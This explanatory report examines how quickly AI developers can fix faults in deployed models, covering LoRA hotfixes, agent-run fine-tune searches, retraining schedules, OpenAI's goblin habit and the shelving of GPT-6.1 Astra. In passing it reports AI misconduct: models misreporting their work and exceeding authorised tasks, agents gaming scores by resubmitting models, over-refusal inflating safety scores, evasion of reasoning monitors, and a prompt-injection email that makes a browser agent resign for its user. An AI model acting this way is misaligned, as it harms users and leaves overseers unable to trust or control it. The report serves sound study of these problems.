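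O'Brien and colleagues advise developers of the most capable models to keep control of access and take care when partner organisations hold the weights. A developer can follow that advice only before it releases the weights.

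## What does a fine-tuning hotfix take?

When every available version of a model has the same fault, the developer can try to remove it by fine-tuning. For a narrow fault in a small model, training can take as little as five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Most of the time and money goes into working out what to train on and checking what else the training changed.

### The procedure

Take the invented chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong dose for a common medicine. Its developer would work through five stages:

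1. Collect failing examples. Engineers gather the questions that produced wrong doses, then vary the wording, the patient's age and the length of the conversation. Users who complained will have found only some of the questions that trigger the fault.
2. Write the wanted answers. A pharmacist supplies the right dose for each question. The set also needs questions that the model already answers well, or training may teach it to give the new dose for every medicine, or to refuse all questions about doses.
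3. Train the model on these examples.
4. Test the result. Testers ask new questions about the medicine to see whether the fault has gone, and run other tests to see whether the model has become worse at anything else.
5. Release it. The operator moves users to the corrected model, much as it would in a rollback.

If the model fails a test, the engineers revise the examples or the training, so the total time depends heavily on how many rounds they need.

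### How LoRA makes training cheaper

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. A model holds most of its weights in large grids called matrices. If W is one of these, LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. Wherever the original model used W, the corrected model uses

W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. The developer chooses a rank, which limits how complicated the change can be. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as W.

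A LoRA hotfix can be small enough to distribute like a software patch. Yang and Lo produced one of 13.9 MB for CodeGen-2B, a code-writing model that takes up 5.69 GB. Anyone running their own copy of the model could download the hotfix without replacing the whole model.

LoRA saves less time than the small number of parameters it trains would suggest, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model. On the smaller CodeGen-350M, Yang and Lo measured 16.8 minutes for LoRA and 71.1 minutes for full fine-tuning with the same data and GPU. These appear to be times for a single pass through the data, though the wording is ambiguous. If so, the five passes they used to train this model would take 84 minutes with LoRA and nearly six hours with full fine-tuning.

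### An experiment with outdated code

The CodeGen models in the 2024 study had 350 million and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than today's commercial chatbots. The study is still useful because it measured each part of a hotfix separately.

Yang and Lo started with 16,899 one-line bugs that programmers had already fixed. Each example included the surrounding code, the buggy line and the fixed line. They used 80% of the examples for training and kept 10% for the final test, in which each model wrote about 16,900 completions, ten for each prompt. They then counted how many completions exactly matched the buggy line and how many exactly matched the fixed one.

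| Model | Fix | Buggy lines | Fixed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | None | 2,943 | 1,829 |
| CodeGen-350M | Comment in the prompt | 2,720 | 2,069 |
| CodeGen-350M | LoRA | 1,639 | 3,811 |
| CodeGen-2B | None | 3,393 | 2,555 |
| CodeGen-2B | Comment in the prompt | 3,027 | 2,718 |
| CodeGen-2B | LoRA | 1,753 | 5,196 |
| CodeGen-2B | QLoRA (4-bit) | 1,681 | 5,152 |

LoRA on the smaller model produced the biggest increase in fixed code, which Yang and Lo give as 108.42%. QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely, produced the biggest drop in buggy code, 50.47%, on the larger model.

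After the best of these fixes, the models still wrote the known bug in about one in ten completions. A software patch that replaced the faulty line would have removed the bug entirely. The count of fixed lines may be slightly low, since it excludes correct completions that differed from the programmer's own repair.

Changing the prompt needed no training but achieved much less, cutting buggy lines by 7.58% on the smaller model and 10.79% on the larger one. The prompt also included an unusually helpful hint, a comment that another model had written to describe the corrected line. A developer who doesn't know what a user is about to write couldn't supply such a specific hint.

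The results depended heavily on the training objective, or loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. Training with the usual loss makes every part of a corrected example more likely, including code that was never wrong, and it cut the smaller model's buggy lines by 11.38%. When Yang and Lo applied the loss only to the newly corrected code, buggy lines fell by 37.81%.

They also tried training the model only to avoid the buggy code. The model then produced no buggy lines and no fixed lines either, because it had lost the ability to write meaningful code. Judged by its bug count alone, this was a perfect fix. The most successful objective combined the two aims:

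L = ½ × [L_fixed + L_fixed ÷ (L_fixed + L_buggy)]

L_fixed is low when the model is likely to write the fixed code, and L_buggy is high when it is unlikely to write the buggy code. Lowering L_fixed and raising L_buggy both reduce L. But the fraction can't fall below zero, so making the buggy code ever less likely can reduce L by only a limited amount, and training still has to keep L_fixed low.

The combined objective still did some damage. Yang and Lo gave the models 164 programming problems and allowed 100 attempts at each. The larger model's share of solved problems fell from 32.9% to 30.4%. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, the share recovered to 31.1%, and the remaining loss was not statistically significant. But that loss is about three problems out of 164, and the test is too small to distinguish such a decline from chance.

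### The five-minute fix

The same models sometimes reproduced email addresses memorised in training. Yang and Lo found about 1,700 addresses in 20,000 outputs from CodeGen-350M. After a LoRA hotfix taught the model to write a placeholder instead, the same number of outputs contained about 12. The reduction was 99.30% for this model and 97.96% for the larger one. Hotfixing the smaller model took about five minutes on one GPU.

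It was quick because Yang and Lo needed only 640 examples, and other people had already done the slow work of labeling them. The examples came from a public dataset in which 1,399 paid workers in 35 countries had marked personal information in 12,099 samples of code. A program could then easily write the wanted answers by replacing every marked address with the same placeholder.

The dataset also marked usernames and passwords, which are at least as sensitive as email addresses. Yang and Lo worked only on email addresses because the detection tool was less reliable for the other two. When it flagged something as an email address, it was right 97.73% of the time, compared with 70.94% for passwords and 52.20% for usernames. They could have trained a fix for passwords in a similar time, but they would have struggled to show that it worked.

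PolyCoder, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, took six weeks to train on eight GPUs, or 8,064 GPU-hours (8 × 42 × 24). Retraining it the same way would take nearly 97,000 times as much GPU time as the five-minute fix on one GPU. The fix for outdated code used more data and took about 1.4 GPU-hours if its five passes lasted 84 minutes, in which case retraining would take about 5,760 times as much GPU time.

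These ratios exaggerate the advantage of a hotfix. PolyCoder has nearly eight times as many parameters as CodeGen-350M, and adjusting for size alone would bring 5,760 down to about 750. The two training runs also used different GPUs. More importantly, PolyCoder's six weeks of training gave it all its abilities, whereas the hotfix adjusted one behavior in a model that somebody else had already trained. A developer can also include thousands of corrections in a single retraining run, while each hotfix needs its own examples and checks. Retraining would also let the developer remove the old code from the training data, whereas the hotfix only made the model less likely to repeat it.

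### Why engineers distrust published repair methods

Yang and Lo measured damage mainly through programming ability. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of side effects. The researchers applied 16 published methods to five image classifiers, from an eight-layer network that reads handwritten digits to a 249-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Some methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model, and others alter particular layers or individual neurons. After each repair, the researchers measured the mistakes corrected, the new mistakes introduced, and the effects on accuracy, fairness and resistance to images that attackers had subtly altered.

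Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and classifier corrected more than 5% of the faults without reducing overall accuracy. Ten of those 11 used methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model, which somewhat supports fine-tuning over narrower edits. But methods that corrected many faults tended to introduce new ones. Editable Training, which trains a model to be easier to correct later, fixed about 36% of faults and introduced about 12% new ones.

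The repairs took from 13 seconds to 323 hours, and longer runs didn't always give better results. A method called Apricot ran for about 14 hours on the digit reader and corrected over 70% of its faults. On a 69-layer classifier, it ran for 147 hours and corrected 2.62%. On the 249-layer one, it reduced accuracy by more than 10%, which You and colleagues counted as a failed repair.

An interview study cited in the paper found that practitioners do not adopt these repair methods. They gave two reasons. They didn't trust the published results, because researchers had tested each method on different data and sometimes used the test data to make the repair. They also worried that a repair would damage fairness, robustness or behaviour that users relied on. The new results suggest that both concerns were reasonable.

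Still, all five models were image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how well fine-tuning would work on a chatbot. The practitioners also rejected only a particular set of research methods. Developers of language models fine-tune them routinely, and some now use AI to search for the right fine-tune.

### Using AI agents to find the fix

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this approach on ten unwanted behaviours, including flattery, deception and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. They did the work in a research fellowship run by Anthropic. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each behaviour. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, fine-tuned a small open-weight model and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It then read the scores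 and tried again.

Each training run took about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful data-centre GPU, for target models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The search for a fix could last up to 48 hours, and the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour. That is about 75 GPU-hours of training per behaviour, compared with half a GPU-hour to train the winning method alone.

On average, a search reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run, so a developer in a hurry could stop well before 48 hours and still get most of the benefit.

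The best method improved results for all ten behaviours on a test that the agents had never seen, but by varying amounts. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the deception score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, while the score for obeying hidden instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

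Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours that the researchers had chosen, and on average the agents took 6.4 hours to reach that point. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

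*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes a model to remove safety failures, such as flattery and political bias, with little human involvement.

The searches took far more computing on larger models. Chen and colleagues ran one on a 32-billion-parameter model and another on a 72-billion-parameter model, tackling ten safety problems together. In each search, twelve agents had eight H100 GPUs apiece for seven days, or 16,128 available GPU-hours. That is twice the number PolyCoder's entire training used, and on much faster hardware. The agents found the best method for the 72-billion-parameter model 80 hours before the end, and the last 112 attempts failed to improve on it.

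The experiment closest to a commercial model used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its safety training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. For comparison, the developers of Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human judgements to shape its behaviour.

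A few thousand well-chosen examples can therefore change a large model's behaviour substantially. But the 65% figure may be too favourable, because the agent had used the same audit to choose among its attempts. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, and the early version of Opus 4.8 was not in public use. They report how long the search took but give no GPU-hours for this experiment, so the training cost is unknown.

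### A fine-tune that reached the public

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a correction to Atlas, a deployed web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click buttons and send emails. Atlas's main weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

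OpenAI trained a second model to find attacks on its browser agent. The attacker writes a malicious message and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the message, often several times, before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the browser agent to ignore the attacks that worked.

In one example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. By December 2025, OpenAI had trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, released it to every Atlas user, and strengthened the safeguards around the model.

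OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop" but doesn't publish how long a cycle takes, what it costs or how many attacks still succeed afterwards. The account is good evidence that a developer can retrain a live product to fix a specific fault, but weak evidence of how quickly. It also suggests that much of the effort goes into finding attacks to train on. OpenAI describes this search as "high-compute", and it had to build both the attacker and the simulator before it had any of these examples.

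OpenAI plans to keep repeating the cycle because it expects attackers to adapt and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

### Where the time and money go

Chen and colleagues give enough detail to estimate what it cost to fix one behaviour in a small model. They put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. They don't give a price for the GPUs, so the table is based on an assumed $4 an hour for an H200.

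| Item | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the winning method once | 0.5 GPU-hours | $2 |
| Train all 150 or so methods | 75 GPU-hours | $300 |
| Run five agents for up to 48 hours | Up to 240 agent-hours | Up to $960 |
| Pay one researcher for one untested idea | Up to 8 hours | Up to $1,200 |

If the agents use their full 48 hours, the search costs about $1,260, of which the winning training run makes up roughly 1/600. A developer who guessed the right method on the first try would save nearly all of that money, but would still need a way to know the guess was right.

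The table also leaves out the work of preparing the tests. Chen and colleagues used four to six safety tests for each behaviour, and before accepting a test they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers by hand. They therefore had to read about 200 to 300 items for each behaviour before the agents could start. Other researchers had already created most of the underlying tests, and creating a test takes far longer than checking one this way.

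Using a single test would have been cheaper, but it would have made the fix look more effective than it was. In one trial, the agents worked on hidden instructions with only one test to guide them. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but only 2.0% on a second test of the same behaviour, and it made the model worse on a third.

Tests for damage to a model's other abilities have to be large as well as varied. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Yet all ten winning methods scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the test had only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish a loss of that size from chance. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many prompts, and the developer would have to run them again after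 every attempt.

A model can also appear to improve by refusing to help. In the search on the 32-billion-parameter model, one attempt produced a model with more than twice the winner's safety score, but that model also refused harmless requests more often. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 attempts in that search, 69 of them at least partly for this reason. The invented chatbot could likewise stop giving wrong doses by refusing to discuss medicine at all, and a test that counted only wrong doses would not detect those refusals.

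Agents' work also has to be checked for cheating. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in case it scored higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported fix, but the researchers needed a separate monitoring system to find them.

These costs exclude diagnosis, because the researchers chose behaviours that were already well understood. Developers often have to fix behaviours they understand less well. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it could not identify a single root cause. Its checks before release hadn't shown that the models could misbehave so seriously. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. A fine-tune would have to pass such a test, but Anthropic could write it only after learning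 of the failure.

How much the data costs depends on the fault. Chen and colleagues' agents rarely needed people to write answers. About three-quarters of their methods used text produced by the target model, which the agents filtered with simple rules or paired with counterexamples. This works when a program can recognise a good answer, but less well for medical advice, where a fluent answer can contain the wrong number.

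Suppose the wrong-dose fix needs 640 examples, as many as the email fix, and a pharmacist spends five minutes writing each one, or 53 hours in total. Testers would then ask the corrected model 200 new questions and collect 25 answers to each, the number that Arif and colleagues used, for 5,000 answers in all. If software marks them all and the pharmacist rechecks one in ten at two minutes each, the rechecking would take another 17 hours. Even a full hour of training would be less than 2% of the total time. If the first attempt makes the model too cautious, much of the checking would have to happen again.

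Training could take a larger share for a frontier model. Such a model needs many GPUs even to run, and some faults may need reinforcement learning, which the agents seldom tried because it didn't fit into half an hour on one GPU. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so a developer would need many long runs to see whether a fix worked.

The other work can get faster with practice. A developer can reuse a test for flattery or wrong doses on every later version of the model, and OpenAI can use the same automated attacker to look for the next weakness. The first correction of a given kind is therefore likely to be the slowest, because the developer has to build both the fix and the tools to check it.

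## How long is the wait for the next training run?

Developers often leave a correction for the next model, which they are going to train anyway, rather than run a separate fine-tune for every fault. Judging by OpenAI's recent releases, the wait can be about a month if the correction is ready in time, and more than seven months if it just misses the start of a run.

### Two kinds of training run

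The wait depends partly on where the fault came from. If it came from post-training, the developer can keep the base model and repeat the later stages with different examples or rewards. If it came from the pretraining data, the developer can wait for a newly pretrained base model or try to correct the fault with further training, which is quicker but may leave some of the old behaviour in place, as the hotfix for outdated code did.

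Some corrections use both routes. OpenAI says it improved the alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, through changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Any improvement that relied on a different pretraining mix could reach users only through a new base model.

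A new base model may also lack corrections that the developer made to the old one. To check for this, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that testers had found in earlier rounds. Software engineers likewise rerun old tests on a new version of a program.

### What a run costs and how long it lasts

European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). It omits the cost, the computing time and the split between pretraining and post-training.

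DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has published a much fuller account of an older model. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The last column of the table shows the GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs in the cluster.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 GPUs |
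|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million | 54 days |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours |

Post-training used less than 0.2% of the computing. The figures leave out staff, earlier experiments and failed attempts, so the whole project cost considerably more than $5.6 million. They also predate a large increase in reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released a year later, the company reported using more than 10% as much computing for post-training as for pretraining. A tenth of V3's pretraining would take more than five days on the same cluster.

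American frontier developers probably spend far more on pretraining. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The projection predates GPT-6 Astra by more than two years, so it suggests only an order of magnitude for the cost of today's models.

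Correcting most faults doesn't have to add to this cost. If a correction is ready before the run begins, the developer pays only to prepare and test it, because the run would take place anyway. If post-training takes days of computing, most of the weeks or months between releases must be spent on other work, such as collecting data, trying out methods, and testing and approving the result.

### How often new models appear

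The table lists OpenAI's main releases since August 2025. The dates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are when OpenAI put them on the EU market.

| Model | Release | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | About 1 month |
| GPT-5.4 | By mid-March 2026 | Up to 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
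| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 133 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 days |

These gaps don't show when training began or how much of the model OpenAI retrained. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and the one for GPT-6 Astra each state that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". If each of the three had a newly pretrained base, OpenAI released a new base every 133 days, or 19 weeks.

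That reading may be too generous, because two released models could share a base that OpenAI never released, and the statement would arguably still be true of both. The summaries also give little detail. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by a research lab in Dublin, grades all three C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

OpenAI applies each summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so it evidently expects to release more versions of a model after the first. Each later version gives a post-training correction another chance to reach users. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna) between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT without changing its version number, and ran a fresh set of safety tests for the update.

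But a product line may also skip a version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report, compares the model mainly with GPT-5.3 Instant, because OpenAI never made a GPT-5.4 Instant. If OpenAI had corrected a fault in GPT-5.4, people using the Instant line could have waited until May for the same correction, unless the company updated their model separately.

Anthropic's pace is similar. AIAL lists seven versions of Anthropic's Opus model, from Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, an average of about one every ten weeks. Again, it isn't clear from the version numbers which of them had a new base.

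### Why a correction has a deadline

Training stages run in order, so a correction has to be ready before its stage begins. Once a model has learned from a batch of data, deleting the batch doesn't undo the learning. A developer who discovers a faulty reward halfway through reinforcement learning can change it for the rest of the run, but what the model has already learned from it may persist. To remove that learning reliably, the developer has to return to a copy of the model saved before the fault appeared, and lose the training done since.

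This loss is small in post-training and large in pretraining, where few faults are bad enough to justify starting again. If DeepSeek had found a serious fault in its data on day 40 of V3's pretraining and restarted, it would have lost about $3.9 million of computing and delayed the model by 40 days.

OpenAI's training summaries show roughly when the data for each model closed.

| Model | Last web pages OpenAI crawled | Newest data of any kind | Release | Newest data to release |
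|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 102 to 132 days |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | February 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 54 to 81 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | May 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 28 days |

OpenAI stopped crawling the web for each model between three and five months before releasing it. It kept collecting other data after that, in GPT-6 Astra's case until four weeks before the release. The summaries don't show which training stage used the newest data, but it was probably a late one. A small set of new examples can therefore be added to the training data quite close to a model's release, while a change to the bulk of the web data has to be ready months earlier.

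Suppose OpenAI keeps releasing a model of this kind every 133 days and closes its data 28 days before each release. A correction that is ready the day before the data closes reaches users in about 29 days. One that is ready the day after has to wait for the following model, about 160 days in all. The average wait, for corrections finished at random times, is about 95 days:

average wait = 28 + 133 ÷ 2 = 94.5 days

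If the correction must go into the crawled web data, and collection of that data ends 95 days before release, the wait ranges from 95 to 228 days and averages about 162. Releasing twice as often would shorten the average wait by about 33 days. Ending collection later would also shorten it, but would leave the developer less time to test how the new data affected the model.

These sums leave out the time it takes to find the cause of a fault and write the correction. They also assume the first attempt works. If it fails, the developer may not learn this until the new model is nearly finished, and the correction then has to wait for another run.

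### The goblin habit

OpenAI missed a deadline of this kind in early 2026, with a mostly funny fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began habitually mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both in the check. Since the release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

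Both OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked for the cause. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality for it, and one option was "Nerdy". Responses with that personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response.

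The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

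OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI thinks fine-tuning then strengthened the habit, because the reward had made creature words more common in the model's answers and OpenAI reused some of those answers as fine-tuning examples.

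OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and a search of that model's fine-tuning examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

| Date | The habit | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | "Goblin" is up 175% after GPT-5.1 | Measures the rise but doesn't trace the cause |
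| February 2026 | Creature words are in the examples for GPT-5.5 at some point before its release | Collects the newest data for GPT-5.5 |
| By mid-March 2026 | Mentions rise again with GPT-5.4 | Releases GPT-5.4 and then retires the Nerdy personality |
| After GPT-5.4's release, on a date OpenAI doesn't give | The cause is known, but GPT-5.5 is already in training | Removes the reward and filters the data |
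| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 mentions creatures more often than GPT-5.4 | Releases GPT-5.5, with an instruction against creatures in Codex |
| 29 April 2026 | Users are joking about the instruction | Publishes its explanation |

Retiring the Nerdy personality immediately reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, because that personality had produced the answers with the most goblins. It didn't help with GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality but had learned the habit anyway. OpenAI staff noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they added a line to the prompt to deal with it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the line twice in the same set of instructions.

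OpenAI measured the habit about three months before it collected the newest data for GPT-5.5. If it had traced the habit to the reward in November, it could probably have cleaned the examples before using them. But at the time, a harmless word that had become more common gave the company little reason to start a research project, and the cause was easier to find once the habit had grown.

OpenAI published its account six days after GPT-5.5 came out, too early to establish whether the cleaned data had worked in a later model. Later models could also have picked up the habit from earlier models that helped train them. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 among the models that wrote synthetic training data for GPT-5.5, and it lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among those that wrote data for GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), other models also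 had a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

A fault can therefore survive a complete retraining if the faulty model writes some of the examples for its successor, unless the developer filters out the examples that show it. Mentions of goblins are relatively easy to filter because a program can search for the word. Flattery or a tendency to overstate results would be much harder, since no list of words identifies them.

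### Sending GPT-6.1 Astra back

A developer that finds a fault before release can protect the public from it by holding the model back. OpenAI did this on 28 September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and Codex.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor, sometimes giving an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

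The model had improved in other ways. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Jain said it was less inclined to avoid tasks. Jain spoke of a trade-off only in general terms, but the improvement and the faults may be connected, since a model that has learned to finish more of its work may also push past more limits. If so, the developer can't simply train the faults away and keep everything else.

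OpenAI gave no new date when it shelved GPT-6.1. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 50 days later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). During that time OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems for security reasons and then resumed it, so the work itself may have taken less than 50 days. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a retrained GPT-6.1 or the product of a separate run, so the 50 days are only a rough guide to how long it takes to correct a model.

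OpenAI continued other releases during the delay. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that the company upgraded the cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference, a few weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra. Customers who wanted the most capable model kept using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they missed any improvements in GPT-6.1 but also avoided its faults.

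The extra weeks didn't resolve every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in part in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the version customers already had, it doesn't establish how far GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved model.

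OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. According to thezvi, this only partly made up for the weaker resistance to jailbreaks. The cause of the weakness may be hard to isolate, as it was with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the release mainly as an improvement in professional work, coding and cost. A customer who wants only the corrected behaviour has to accept all the other changes too.

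Deciding when a model is ready may also be getting harder. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi argues that the newer model may therefore be worse despite similar scores, because a model that recognises a test can behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's results don't prove this, but they make good scores weaker evidence that another round of training has removed a fault.

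## Do stopgap prompts and filters pile up without review?

Until a fine-tune or a new model is ready, a developer can contain a fault by adding a line to the system prompt or retraining a filter on a few reported examples. Both leave the model's weights unchanged, so the fault remains, and somebody later has to decide whether each stopgap is worth keeping. The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chatbot, Claude, suggest that lines build up while a model is in service and that the company removes many of them when it releases the next one. There is no comparable public record for filters.

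### A new line in the system prompt

Anthropic has used this method on a problem similar to the invented chatbot's wrong doses. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that reprints the prompts in English, gives the model's instructions on three dates. Between 24 July and 30 October 2026, Anthropic added about 200 words on over-the-counter medicines for children. These instruct Claude to look up the product's label and report the dose it gives for the child's age and weight. If Claude can't find the label, it should refer the parent to the packaging, a pharmacist or a doctor rather than give a number from memory.

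Such a rule takes effect almost immediately, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. This one applies only when the person explicitly says the medicine is for a child, so it doesn't cover a parent who asks for a dose without mentioning the child.

The model processes the whole prompt with every request. In 2025 Drew Breunig, who writes about AI, studied a leaked Claude prompt of 16,739 words. He put the nearly identical prompt for the next model at about 23,000 tokens, over 11% of the text the model could handle at once. The programmer Simon Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, gives the 2025 price of Claude Sonnet 4 as $3 per million input tokens. At that price, the medicine rule would add about $900 to the cost of a million requests, and a whole 23,000-token prompt would add $69,000. Anthropic presumably spends less than it charges, and reusing the saved results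 of processing the prompt lowers its costs further.

A bigger weakness is that the model may not follow the line. Yang and Lo's hint in the prompt did little to stop their models from writing outdated code. Breunig found repeated reminders in Claude's prompt not to search the web when it could answer without searching, which suggested to him that the behavior was hard to eliminate. Models may also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic appends a separate reminder to users' messages to help Claude follow its instructions in long conversations.

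A model can also follow a prompt too closely. The September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model than Opus 5, included a copyright example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports typing in the same request and getting almost the same reply, including the axolotl.

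Anthropic found in tests that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the chatbot's prompt than through the API without a prompt. But updates to the chatbot's prompt don't apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. A company that builds its own product on Claude has to write its own medicine rule, and it may not know that it needs one.

### A retrained filter

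To build a filter for the wrong doses, engineers would have a language model write many variations on a few reported conversations. They would add harmless medical questions and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on jailbreaks. Given one example of each jailbreaking strategy, their best filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15.

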